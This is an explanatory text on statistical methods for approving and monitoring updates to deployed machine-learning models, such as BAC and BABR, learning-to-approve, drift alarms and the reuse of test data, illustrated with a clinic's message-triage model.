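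Suppose the clinic started with model 0 and later approved model 1. Model 2 is still under evaluation when the developer submits model 3. The gate sets a level for model 3, say 1%, and a maximum waiting time of five months. It evaluates model 3 only on messages that arrive after submission, since the developer may have trained it on earlier ones.

The clinic wants to check the results each month rather than wait until the end, so it uses a *group-sequential test*. This test has a planned number of checks and divides the 1% among them by a rule fixed in advance. If model 3 has not passed after five months, the gate rejects it.

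At each look, the gate compares model 3 with model 0 first, then with model 1. It also prepares a comparison with model 2, which might be approved in the meantime. Without that comparison, if model 2 became the current model, the gate would have no valid test of model 3 against it and could not approve model 3. If model 2 fails, model 3 doesn't have to beat it.

Model 3 must pass each comparison before moving on to the next, a procedure called *gate-keeping*. Every comparison can use the full 1%, because a candidate that must pass every test gets no extra chances. If models tend to improve, starting with the oldest gives candidates the best chance, because it is the easiest to beat.

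The last part is the budget, which keeps the total level of BAC's tests in a moving window below a limit. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 and the window was 15 periods, so an even split gives each test a level of a little over 1%. When a test leaves the window, its level becomes available again.

By the union bound, the expected number of bad approvals in any window is then at most 0.2. This is much weaker than a lifetime guarantee, because it permits about 2.5 expected bad approvals over 200 periods. An infinite window would give a lifetime guarantee but lead to alpha-death.

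### Earning budget with a proven improvement

BAC can be too strict for a product that is allowed an occasional setback as long as it improves on average. Feng and colleagues therefore designed a second policy, BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", which earns extra budget as in alpha-investing. It uses the same comparisons for approval but also looks for *benchmarks*. A benchmark is an approved model that has proved superior to the previous benchmark, meaning better on at least one endpoint and no worse on any. The budget becomes

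*sum of levels in the window ≤ α × (1 + new benchmarks in the window)*

With α = 0.2 and two new benchmarks in the window, the levels may total at most 0.6. The policy applies the same condition to all shorter windows, so that the levels don't add up to too much before an old benchmark leaves the window.

Counting approvals instead of benchmarks would be easy to exploit. A model with 82% sensitivity and 78% specificity is an acceptable replacement for one with 80% on both, and vice versa. A developer could keep switching between the two and gain budget each time. Neither would become a benchmark after the other, because each is worse on one endpoint.

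The gate can also declare a benchmark by mistake, so BABR keeps a separate budget for these superiority tests. It bounds the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and does the same for bad benchmarks. Neither ratio accounts for how much each update changes performance. If every update raised or lowered performance by one unit, a ratio of bad approvals below one half would mean that the current model is no worse than the first, but when the changes differ in size, one large loss can outweigh several small gains.

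### Results under five kinds of developer

Feng and colleagues tested the policies on simulated models with two endpoints, sensitivity and specificity, and a margin of 0.05 for each. They ran every scenario 50 times. Reset and Baseline tested each candidate at the 5% level, while BAC and BABR used a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 periods. For comparison, they included a *Blind* policy that approved everything and a *Fixed* policy that kept the first model.

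The first scenario was designed to cause bio-creep. In each of 200 periods, the developer submitted a model that was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one endpoint and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which endpoint got worse. Reset approved 9.86 models on average, counting the first, and ended with a specificity of 0.719 and a sensitivity of 0.715, compared with 0.787 and 0.788 for the unchanged model. BAC approved 1.96 models on average, or about one update per run, and ended at 0.781 and 0.778.

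Baseline also did well here because the first model was the best. It did badly in the second scenario, where candidates improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. Since the first model was weak, Baseline accepted most of the later declines. It approved 43 models on average, with as many as 6.3 bad approvals in a window of 15 periods. Reset approved fewer than four models and made almost no bad approvals.

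In the third scenario, the developer retrained the same simple model as patient data accumulated. In the fourth, every candidate was 4% better on both endpoints than the latest approved model. The table lists the final model's sensitivity, then the average sensitivity over the whole run, both in percent. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement | Retraining on more data | Large improvements |
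|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 / 78.8 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 57.4 / 57.4 | 68.2 / 68.2 |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1 / 76.2 | 95.8 / 92.2 | 80.3 / 79.0 |
| Baseline | 77.9 / 78.1 | 74.9 / 76.6 | 95.8 / 84.5 | 80.3 / 77.9 |
| Reset | 71.5 / 76.1 | 80.1 / 79.1 | 95.6 / 84.0 | 80.2 / 77.1 |
| BAC | 77.8 / 78.4 | 79.9 / 78.7 | 95.2 / 82.5 | 80.1 / 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 / 78.4 | 79.9 / 78.7 | 95.4 / 82.5 | 80.2 / 75.7 |

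Comparing with every approved model was the only approach that avoided a serious decline in both of the first two scenarios, but it reduced average sensitivity in the last two. With retraining, even Reset, which has no budget and compares only with the latest model, averaged eight points below Blind. Most of BAC's loss therefore came from requiring proof at all, and protection against bio-creep added only 1.5 points to the loss.

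In the retraining scenario, all the gates eventually caught up because a gate that missed a small improvement later received a candidate with a larger one, which was easier to confirm. BABR had no advantage over BAC because the models improved too slowly to produce many benchmarks.

Delays did more harm in the fourth scenario, where the developer built each candidate on the latest approved model, so a late approval delayed every later improvement as well. BAC's average was 1.8 points below Reset's, and BABR recovered 0.4 of these points by earning budget. Feng and colleagues write that the final models of BABR and Reset differed by 4% in performance, but their table gives both a final sensitivity of 80.2%, and the difference was in the average over the run.

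On average, the stricter comparison gained 2.3 points under steady decline and lost 1.5 to 1.8 points when candidates were improving. These averages understate its value over a long product life. Under Reset, performance can keep falling for as long as the developer submits slightly worse models, whereas the loss from delay shrinks once performance levels off.

BAC made no bad approvals in the first two scenarios, but 50 runs are too few to measure rare errors, so the chance of a bad approval in any one run could still be as high as about 6%. The results also depend on how quickly the simulated models improve, so Feng and colleagues suggest that deployers run their own simulations with plausible rates of improvement before choosing a window and a margin.

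### When the ranking of the models changes

In the fifth scenario, the population changed over time. The scores of all models rose and fell in waves, and each candidate was worse on average than the current model. When the waves coincided, the candidate was worse at every moment, and BAC made about as few bad approvals as it did with a stable population.

When the waves were half a cycle apart, candidates were temporarily better than the current model. BAC approved some of them, and its final model had a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the model that never changed. That gap depends partly on where in the cycle the simulation ended. Averaged over the run, BAC was 2.5 points worse.

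The clinic could have this problem with a candidate that is unusually good at recognizing influenza. The gate might collect evidence in January and approve the model in February, shortly before influenza messages become rare. Comparing the candidate with every earlier model would not help, because it was better than all of them in January.

For a milder case, in which performance varies but the models' ranking stays the same, Feng and colleagues recommend testing each period separately and then combining the results. Pooling all the data in an ordinary group-sequential test would lead to too many bad approvals. A deployer can check whether the ranking is stable by tracking a moving average of each previously proposed model's score. If the ranking changes, the deployer needs a method designed for drift.

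### Expert review between automatic updates

Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can both limit errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, while an automatic gate handles the updates in between. A team that can keep enlarging its samples needs this analysis less, because larger samples make up for the smaller error levels that come from spreading a lifetime budget across updates.

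Expert review can also catch problems that the chosen endpoints miss. With monthly releases and a review every two years, a deployer could set the window to 24 periods so that one budget covers the whole time between reviews. Splitting a budget of 0.2 evenly would give each test about 0.8%.

However, the review can restart bio-creep. If the experts adopt whichever model is in service as the new reference, the product may decline by another full margin before the next review. With a margin of five points and a review every two years, that could add up to 25 points in a decade. The experts should therefore keep the first model and the best earlier ones as references, unless they have a specific reason to drop them.

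In *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”*, a response to published comments on their study, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed that the policies need substantial extensions before anyone can know whether hospitals can use them safely. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, a joint project with the University of California, San Francisco started in December 2020, worked on two of the open problems: performance that decays over time and the repeated use of one test dataset.

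### Plotting the current model against its predecessors

Deployers should regularly plot the current model's performance against that of the first model and the best earlier one, whatever gate they use. All three models must run on the same fresh, randomly chosen cases. This requires keeping frozen copies of the old models and access to every input they need.

Such a plot makes clear a decline built from losses too small to detect at each release. Suppose the clinic has approved ten updates, each half a point worse than the last. On 2,000 messages, the standard error of the difference between neighboring versions is about 0.55 points, so a half-point loss can't be distinguished from noise. The tenth update, however, is five points worse than the original model. Even if these two disagree on 15% of messages, the standard error of their difference is less than 0.9 points, so the decline is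 more than five standard errors.

Old test reports cannot replace this comparison. Suppose the first model erred on 9% of messages three years ago and the current model errs on 9% today. The current model could still be worse than the first, because the messages may have become easier and the first model might now err on only 6%. Fleming describes a medical version of this mistake. If a trial compares a new antibiotic with vancomycin in patients whose bacteria have become resistant to vancomycin, the two drugs may look equally effective because neither works.

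The clinic should choose the best earlier version from past results and then measure it on new messages. If it picked whichever of ten old versions scored highest on the new sample, that score would be partly due to luck, and the current model would look worse than it is. The plot should also show uncertainty, with a confidence sequence if the clinic intends to act on the plot at any time.

If the current model has fallen clearly behind, the clinic may want to bring back an earlier one. Feng and colleagues assume that companies have no interest in returning to older models, so their policies don't provide for this. The clinic would have to submit the old version as a new candidate. Under BAC, that version would automatically fail, because it is already among the references and no model can be better than itself. A deployer who uses such a gate therefore needs a separate rule for rollbacks.

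## Gating updates when the population changes

The bounds in the earlier sections apply only to the population that supplied the test cases, so a model that passes its test may fail later if the population changes. Suppose the clinic starts serving a second town, where patients describe their symptoms in words that the candidate misreads, and the candidate's error rate rises from 8% to 14%. The exact bound of 9.1% was correct for the old messages but no longer applies. Testing on more of the old messages would not have helped. An 8% error rate on 200,000 of them would have given a bound of 8.1%, which is even further below the new error rate.

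To say anything about next month, the clinic has to assume that next month will resemble the past in some way. So far we have assumed that nothing changes. A weaker assumption, that risk can rise only by a limited amount at a time, is enough to restore a guarantee.

### A limit on how fast risk can rise

Feng assumes that there is a known number V such that, for any model,

*risk in the next period ≤ average risk over the recent window + V*

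This must hold for every window of one to W periods and for every model the developer has built or might build. Within these limits, the population may change in any pattern, even in response to the gate's own decisions.

If U is an upper bound on a model's risk over the window, the risk in the next period exceeds U + V with probability at most α. A cautious clinic could approve a candidate only if U + V is below its limit of 0.11. With V = 0.02, U would have to be below 0.09, and the clinic's candidate, with U = 0.091, would narrowly fail. With V = 0.10, U would have to be below 0.01, which few models could achieve. This rule works only where the population changes slowly.

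The best window is also shorter when the population changes faster. Suppose the clinic labels 2,000 messages a month and a model's error rate climbs by one point each month. With a one-month window, Hoeffding's inequality adds 2.7 points to allow for chance, and next month's risk is one point above the window's average. With a four-month window, that allowance falls to 1.4 points, but next month's risk is 2.5 points above the average. The total is smallest, about 3.4 points, with a two-month window.

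### How large V should be

The theory takes V as given, so the deployer has to find a value. The clinic could run several frozen models on each month's random sample and record the largest rise in any model's error rate from one month to the next.

This record needs large samples. With 75 labelled messages a month and an error rate of 8%, the difference between two months' error rates has a standard error of 4.4 points. Over two years, a rise of eight or nine points would be likely at least once even if nothing had changed. With 2,000 messages a month, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

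A clean record also covers only the models and events that the clinic has already seen. A future model may rely on a feature of the messages that disappears overnight, for instance when the clinic redesigns its contact form. Past data can therefore show that a proposed V is too small, but not that it is large enough. Choosing V requires judging what the worst plausible month would look like, and past disruptions are probably a better guide than ordinary months. In her simulations, Feng set V equal to δ, the loss assigned when the system gives no answer. Since she also set δ equal to the first model's initial risk, this choice of V allowed that risk to double within one period.

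A deployer who can't defend any value of V can use a different guarantee. *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues) describes a method that withholds some of a model's predictions to keep the error rate on the rest, called the selective risk, within a target. The method requires no assumptions about the population or the model. But it limits only the selective risk, and if the model is bad enough, staff could have to handle most cases themselves.

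### Learning how readily to approve

No approval rule is best in every situation. Repeated hypothesis tests work well when the population is stable, but if it changes soon after each approval, they keep approving models that are already out of date. The deployer can't know in advance which situation will arise, so Feng's method, learning-to-approve, learns from the monitoring data which rule to follow.

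It has two layers. In the first, each *strategy* divides its trust among all the models proposed so far and the option of giving no answer. A strategy has three settings: how readily it moves to newer models (η₁), how much it relies on the latest upper bounds (η₂), and how strongly it reacts to each new batch of losses (η₃). Different settings reproduce familiar rules:

- With all three at zero, the strategy never answers.
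- With η₁ close to one and the others at zero, it adopts the latest model as soon as that model meets the limit, which Feng calls *blind approval*.
- With η₁ at one half, a very large η₂ and η₃ at zero, it picks the model with the lowest upper bound, much like repeated hypothesis tests.
- With η₂ at zero and η₃ above zero, it resembles MarkovHedge, an older algorithm designed for populations that may change in the most damaging way possible.

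The second layer weights the strategies by their past losses, and one of them must be a strategy that never answers. In the 2021 version of *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms*, Feng stresses that the method must be able to rescind an approval, because at times no version of the model may perform well.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the clinic uses a strategy with η₁ = 0.5, η₂ = 100 and η₃ = 10. The limit is δ plus a margin, or 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. Three models are available, and the third is new. The starting weights and losses are invented.

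| Option | Starting weight | Upper bound | Weight in use | Loss on the new batch | Updated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.20 | 0.10 (known) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Model 3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

1. *Compute the bounds.* For models 1 and 2, the clinic uses recent messages that arrived after it froze them. No such messages exist for model 3, so its bound comes from data that the developer held back from training. The clinic divides α among all the models, so that the bounds hold together.

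2. *Remove models above the limit.* Model 1's bound is 0.13, so its weight becomes zero. The option of giving no answer always stays, because its loss is exactly δ.

3. *Favor low bounds.* The clinic multiplies each remaining weight by e^(−100 × bound) and rescales the results to add up to one. A bound that is one point lower multiplies the weight by about 2.7, so model 3 overtakes model 2.

4. *Serve the patients.* The system gives no answer on a random 19% of messages. On the rest, it averages the predictions of the two models, with 36% of the weight on model 2 and 64% on model 3.

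5. *Learn from the new labels.* Model 3 does worse than its bound suggested. The clinic goes back to the starting weights of the remaining options and multiplies each by e^(−10 × loss), which moves weight toward model 2.

6. *Make room for the next candidate.* Since η₁ is 0.5, each option passes half of its weight to the models proposed after it, in equal parts.

The first step must use the upper end of each confidence interval, as the algorithm and the proof both do. The preprint's supplement mentions the lower end in one place, but using it would favor models with very little test data, because their wide intervals have low lower ends.

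The second layer repeats the fifth step for whole strategies, multiplying each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ is the *learning rate*. With λ = 1.6, the weight of a strategy with a loss of 0.08 grows only 12% per period relative to that of a strategy with a loss of 0.15. If the two started with equal weights and the gap in losses persisted, the better strategy would take about 21 periods, or almost two years of monthly updates, to reach ten times the other's weight. With λ = 0.7, it would take about 47 periods. The deployed system uses the weighted average of the strategies' choices.

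Unlike a plain gate, this scheme requires the clinic to run several models at once and to withhold some answers at random. Chow's rule would instead withhold answers to the messages on which the models are least confident.

The bounds also require many labels. With 75 labelled messages a month, a three-month window and 50 models sharing α = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality adds almost 12 percentage points to the measured error rate, so the bound would exceed the limit even for a model with no errors. With 2,000 labelled messages a month, it adds 2.3 points.

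### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers T periods with n labelled cases each and m strategies, including the one that never answers. Let s = δ + margin + V. This is the highest risk that an approved model can have in the next period, provided its upper bound was correct. If no upper bound ever fails, Feng's formula simplifies to

*expected average risk ≤ [ λs / (1 − e^(−λs)) ] × [ δ + ln(m)/(λT) + λ/(8n) ]*

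The second bracket starts with δ, the loss from never answering. The next term is the extra loss from finding out which of the m strategies works, and it shrinks as the number of periods grows. The last term accounts for chance variation in the monitoring data. The first bracket is always greater than one and grows with both λ and s. A higher learning rate therefore shortens the search but makes the method more vulnerable to a misleading period.

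For δ = 0.10, a margin of 0.01, V = 0.10, 50 periods, 12 strategies, a learning rate of 1.6 and unlimited data, s is 0.21. The first bracket is 1.18 and the second is 0.10 + 0.031 = 0.131, so the bound is 0.154.

The classical formula for this kind of learning gives 0.263. It is the same formula with s = 1, because it allows for a strategy getting every case wrong. With 12 strategies and 50 periods, no learning rate brings the classical bound below about 0.235. The target in Feng's simulations was an average of at most 1.6 × δ, which would be 0.16 here, so the classical formula could not have supported it.

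With 75 labelled cases per period, the bound rises from 0.154 to 0.157. If there is also a 10% chance in each period that some upper bound fails, though never by more than 0.15, the bound rises to 0.159.

Under Feng's formula, the bound rises to 0.166 if the true V is 0.20 and to 0.179 if it is 0.30. If no limit on drift holds, the classical bound of 0.263 still applies because its formula doesn't use V. Underestimating V therefore weakens the guarantee on the average but doesn't remove it. However, the ceiling of 0.21 on an approved model's risk in the next period is no longer guaranteed once the population changes by more than the assumed V.

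The theorem limits the expected average risk and doesn't certify any single release. A clinic could spend 24 of the 50 periods at a risk of 0.21 and the other 26 at 0.10, and its average of 0.153 would be within the bound of 0.154. "Expected" means averaged over the random samples the clinic might have drawn, so the average from an unlucky series of samples can exceed the bound.

The guarantee is also weak for short series. Over 12 monthly periods with the same settings, the formula gives 0.27, which is above the 0.21 ceiling that already follows from V. Even over 50 periods, the bound is higher than the 0.10 from never answering. The clinic accepts that it may do worse than 0.10 in exchange for the chance of doing much better.

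Finally, the loss must lie between 0 and 1, and averaging several predictions must never give a higher loss than the average of their separate losses. A right-or-wrong score breaks the second condition, because two models can each be narrowly right on a different case while their averaged prediction is wrong on both. The clinic can avoid this problem by picking one model at random for each message, according to the weights.

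### Results in simulations and on real records

Feng simulated 50 periods with 75 labelled cases in each and ran every setting 15 times. She compared the learned policy with four fixed strategies: never answering, blind approval, repeated t-tests (a standard test for comparing averages) and MarkovHedge.

| Population | Candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Changes whenever the t-tests approve a new model | Retrained on the last four periods | T-tests did poorly and MarkovHedge did well; the learned policy withheld more answers over time |
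| Small random changes every four periods | Retrained on the last one to five periods, in rotation | The learned policy had a lower average risk than every fixed strategy |
| Stable | Retrained on all data so far | T-tests did well and MarkovHedge did poorly; the learned policy withheld fewer answers over time |
| Stable | Usually retrained on only the last two periods, so most were harmful | The same pattern |

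These outcomes are for a learned policy with 12 strategies. It matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four settings, while a version that searched only among the four fixed strategies did not. In the setting with small frequent changes, the 12-strategy version gradually converged on the configuration used in the clinic's example, which none of the fixed strategies resembles. A deployer should therefore give the method a wide range of strategies. Going from 4 to 12 raises the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on their number only through a logarithm.

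The first test on real data used MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients treated in Boston between 2009 and 2019. The task was to predict deaths in hospital, and a simulated developer retrained the model every quarter on the previous two years of data. With δ at 0.1, the first model's risk rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Blind approval had the lowest average risk, 0.075, while the learned policy and the repeated t-tests stayed around 0.08. MarkovHedge did poorly because it withheld too many predictions.

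Caution raised average risk by about 0.005 here. Over time the learned policy moved toward blind approval, as it should when every update is helpful. But the drift in the data was mild, partly because the database shifts patients' dates at random to protect their privacy, which blurs changes over time. MIMIC-IV is therefore more a test of whether the method hinders good updates than of whether it protects patients from bad ones.

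Drift was stronger in the second test, which used Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018. Models predicted a reviewer's rating, from one to five stars, based on the text of the review. The loss was the number of stars the prediction was off by, and δ was 1. A model trained only on reviews from January 2008 started with an average loss of 0.85 and ended at 1.15, so by then it was worse than giving no answer. Repeated t-tests on monthly updates did best, and the learned policy did almost as well.

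The t-tests thus did at least as well as learning-to-approve, the more complicated method, on both real datasets. The evidence for learning-to-approve is the simulation in which t-tests failed and the theorem, which offers protection that t-tests lack. Whether that protection justifies the added complexity depends on how likely the deployer thinks such damaging changes are. Nobody had yet run an approved medical model that kept changing in this way, so Feng had no records from one to test the method on.

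### Raising an alarm when risk has risen

Between releases, the clinic needs to know whether the current model is getting worse. Many monitoring tools look for any change in the inputs, but some changes are harmless. If the clinic starts receiving more messages about prescriptions, which the model handles well, the error rate may even fall.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test the risk itself. Their rule is:

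*Raise the alarm if the lower bound on risk since release exceeds the upper bound on risk before release plus a tolerance.*

The first bound is a confidence sequence, which the clinic updates with every new label. The second is computed once from a fixed sample. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing and the risk never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

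The clinic's current model made errors on 9% of 10,000 older messages, which gives an exact upper bound of 9.6% on its risk. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the new risk passes 11.6%. With a well-chosen bet, an error rate of 20% would trigger the alarm after about 130 labelled messages, 15% after about 700, and 13% after about 4,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

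The betting bounds assume that the risk stays constant after release. If the risk keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another type of confidence sequence to track the *running risk*, the average risk since monitoring began. This version needs independent cases but no limit V on drift, because it doesn't bound future risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the same kind of running average against the risk under normal conditions.

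A running average is slow to reflect a sudden decline after a long good period. Suppose the clinic labels 1,000 messages a day and the error rate is 9% for 100 days, then jumps to 20%. The running average takes another 31 days to reach 11.6%, and its lower bound takes even longer.

The clinic can instead start a new test every day and act on the first alarm from any of them. This catches sudden changes sooner, but false alarms will eventually occur. The average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1/α days, where α is the false-alarm probability of each test. To be sure of an average of at least 1,000 days, the clinic would need α = 0.001.

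Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Clean images did not trigger the alarm. Shifting the digits within the image, which looks like the mildest distortion to a human, was the most harmful distortion and the only one that was consistently harmful. In a second experiment, the system predicted a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was how often the set missed the right one. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently raised this loss beyond the tolerance of five points. A monitor that detects any change in the images could have raised an alarm for the lighter fog too.

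A model isn't proven safe just because such an alarm hasn't triggered. On the clinic's 2,000 newest messages, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 6% on the current model's risk, far too low to trigger the alarm, but the upper bound is above the 11% limit.

### Choosing a response under a labelling budget

Drift2Act, a controller by Lamaakal and colleagues, uses an upper bound on average loss over a recent window. If the bound exceeds a limit, Drift2Act hands cases to people and schedules either retraining or a rollback to an older version. Otherwise, Drift2Act chooses its response based on the likely type of drift.

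Automatic checks compare recent inputs with older ones, mostly without labels. The controller uses these checks to estimate how likely it is that the inputs have changed, that the right answers for the same inputs have changed, or that only a subgroup is affected. It then chooses among actions that need few resources, weighing the resources each needs against its expected benefit for the likely type of drift. It can do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence, adapt the model slightly to recent inputs, or buy more labels within a total budget.

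The costs, in artificial units, are 0.05 for a label, 0.3 for a handoff, 1.5 for a return to an older version and 12 for a retraining.

The risk guarantee holds even if the deployer guesses the type of drift wrong. With probability at least 95%, the true average loss in the window is below the bound at every step, as long as the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the labelled cases are a random sample of the window. The bound doesn't include V because it applies only to cases the system has already received. Labels arrive 50 steps late in the experiments, so the window ends 50 steps in the past. To bound the risk of the next case, the deployer would still have to add a V that covers this delay.

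Keeping the bound valid at every step also takes many labels, because the stated formula divides the 5% among all steps and all possible sample sizes. By the thousandth step, a model with no errors would need about 370 labelled cases in the window for its bound to fall below the limit of 0.20 used in the experiments.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from several hospitals, pictures in several artistic styles and an artificial stream of changing photographs. The results for the tissue images were:

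| Method | Total cost | Violations of the risk limit | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Withhold uncertain answers | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the upper bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The full controller had one violation on the artistic pictures and none on the artificial stream. The most informative comparison is with the controller that lacks only the upper bound. Adding the bound removed all seven violations and raised the cost by about a third.

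However, the figures are not quite consistent. The paper defines a violation as a step with risk above the limit, and recovery as the first step after a change with risk at or below it. A system with no violations should therefore recover in zero steps, but the table lists 62. The two columns may use different units, but until that is clear, the reported count of zero violations is weak evidence that the risk never exceeded the limit. The total cost is also surprisingly low, since 370 labels alone would cost 18.5 units, so it may leave out some of the labels used for the bound.

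The controller also puts adapted and retrained models into use immediately and checks them only afterwards. Retraining uses all available labels, including those in the window, so a bound computed on the same cases would make the retrained model look better than it is. A clinic that wants a release gate could keep the controller's monitoring and handoff but treat every adapted or retrained model as a new candidate.

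### When the update changes the population

Releasing an update can change the population and make the update's test results obsolete. Suppose the clinic's candidate catches 50% of urgent messages and correctly leaves 97% of the others alone, as in the earlier example. It passes its silent test with an error rate of 8%. After the release, replies arrive faster, so patients with urgent problems start writing instead of phoning, and the share of urgent messages rises from 10% to 20%. The candidate is as accurate on each kind of message as before, but its overall error rate is now 12.7%, above the limit of 11%.

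A silent test can't reveal this, because patients respond only to the model in use. Labels collected before the update is released come from patients who have not yet reacted to it.

Feng's assumption allows for such reactions, since the population may respond to earlier data, models and approvals, for example when doctors come to trust or distrust a model's advice. But V must be large enough to include the response, which is 4.7 points in this example. The theorem still makes sense here because it compares the system with never answering, which has a loss of δ however the patients behave. A comparison with another model would be harder to interpret, since patients might have behaved differently if the clinic had used that model.

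The clinic can reduce the danger by releasing the update in stages. It could first use the candidate for a random tenth of its patients, label a sample of their messages and compare them with messages from the other patients. It should randomize by patient rather than by message, because patients are the ones who change their habits. A small first stage also makes a small V more plausible, since most of the population hasn't yet experienced the update. But it can miss changes that spread by word of mouth or begin only when everyone has the new system, so the clinic needs a new bound at each stage. Staging also delays good updates for most patients.

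Going back to the old model may not undo the change, because patients who have got used to writing may keep doing so after the clinic withdraws the candidate. With the new mix of messages, the old model's error rate is 11.3%, lower than the candidate's 12.7% but still above the limit.

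## Testing many versions on the same data

Reusing test data can invalidate the bounds even when the population stays the same. Labels are expensive, so after the clinic tests one candidate on its 2,000 messages, it may want to reuse them for the next. But the bounds in the earlier sections assume that the test cases played no part in choosing the candidate. Once the developer knows which versions passed, the next version depends on those cases, even if the developer never sees the messages.

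### How a test set wears out

Suppose coin tosses had decided the 2,000 labels, so that every model has a true error rate of 50%. A developer submits 200 sets of random guesses, and the gate reveals only whether each was wrong on fewer than half of the messages. About 100 sets pass by luck. Each of these matches about 50.9% of the hidden labels, and a majority vote among them combines these small advantages into a model that errs on only about 43% of the 2,000 messages. Hoeffding's inequality still adds only 2.7 points, so the upper bound is about 46%, which is below the true error rate of 50%.

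In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this trick as an attack on the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. The false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so quadrupling the submissions doubles it.

Developers can also do this without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It classified more than 63% of the test cases correctly, although no classifier could be right on more than half of new cases.

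Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a gate that reveals only approvals and rejections. The first model was already the best possible. The developer proposed 50 changes and, whenever one passed, went further in the same direction. The gate tested every change on the same 100 cases at the 10% level, and it approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. The AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. According to the gate's tests, it had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025. Some of these mistakes came from the number of tests and would have occurred with fresh data too.

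### Recognizing a worn test set

The clearest sign that a test set has worn out from repeated use is a gain that disappears on fresh data. Suppose a candidate errs on 8% of the old 2,000 messages but on 10% of 2,000 new ones. The standard error of that difference is 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the population may have changed. To check, the clinic can run its first model on both sets, because the developer froze that model before anyone used the test set. If it does equally well on both, the test set has probably worn out.

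A series of candidates that barely pass is also suspicious. If the bounds for the last six approved candidates all lie between 10.7% and 11%, the developer may have adjusted each one just to get its bound under the limit. But a developer who stops improving a model as soon as it passes would produce the same pattern, so the clinic should retest these models on fresh messages before drawing a conclusion.

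Reusing test data doesn't always do visible harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle. The public ranking used 3,600 cases and the final ranking used another 8,400. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public cases than on the final ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers learn little from a test set if they only use it to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one.

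### How many labels 32 versions need

A deployer who doesn't know how a developer will behave can still allow for the worst case. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests every new version of a model automatically, as software companies do with ordinary code. The deployer states how precise and reliable the test must be, and the system calculates how many labels the test needs.

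Suppose the measured accuracy may be more than one percentage point too high with probability at most 1 in 10,000. For a single version, Hoeffding's inequality requires

*n = ln(10,000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 46,000*

For 32 versions fixed before testing begins, the union bound divides the permitted error by 32:

*n = ln(32 × 10,000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 63,000*

If the developer sees each result before building the next version, there are far more models to consider. The second version may be one model if the first passed and a different one if it failed, giving two possible second versions, four possible third versions, eight possible fourth versions, and so on. The total for 32 versions is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³¹ = 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion possible models.

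The developer will build only 32 of these models. But the strategy determines all 4.3 billion before anyone has seen a result, so each of them, taken alone, is independent of the test cases. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each one, and the union bound adds up the error probabilities:

*2³² × e^(−2n × 0.01²) ≤ 1/10,000*

Taking logarithms gives

*n ≥ [32 ln 2 + ln(10,000)] / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 157,000*

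Each additional version doubles the number of histories and requires about 3,500 more labels. If the developer had to choose all versions in advance, those additional labels would be enough to test twice as many versions.

The calculation also covers a developer who makes random choices, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones. But it assumes that the developer learns nothing about the test cases except whether each version passed or failed. If the test report also lists the misclassified messages, or an engineer sees an exact score, 157,000 labels are no longer enough. The 63,000 labels required for versions fixed in advance are rarely enough for a release gate, because the developer can see which model is in service.

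Comparing a new model with the old one takes more labels because the difference in loss has twice the range. The plain formula requires 642,000 labels for 32 versions. If the two models disagree on at most 10% of cases, a formula that uses the resulting low variance requires only 67,000. The deployer also has to label only the cases on which the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues calculate that this takes 2,188 labels per version, but they leave out the allowance for 32 versions, which raises the number to about 6,800.

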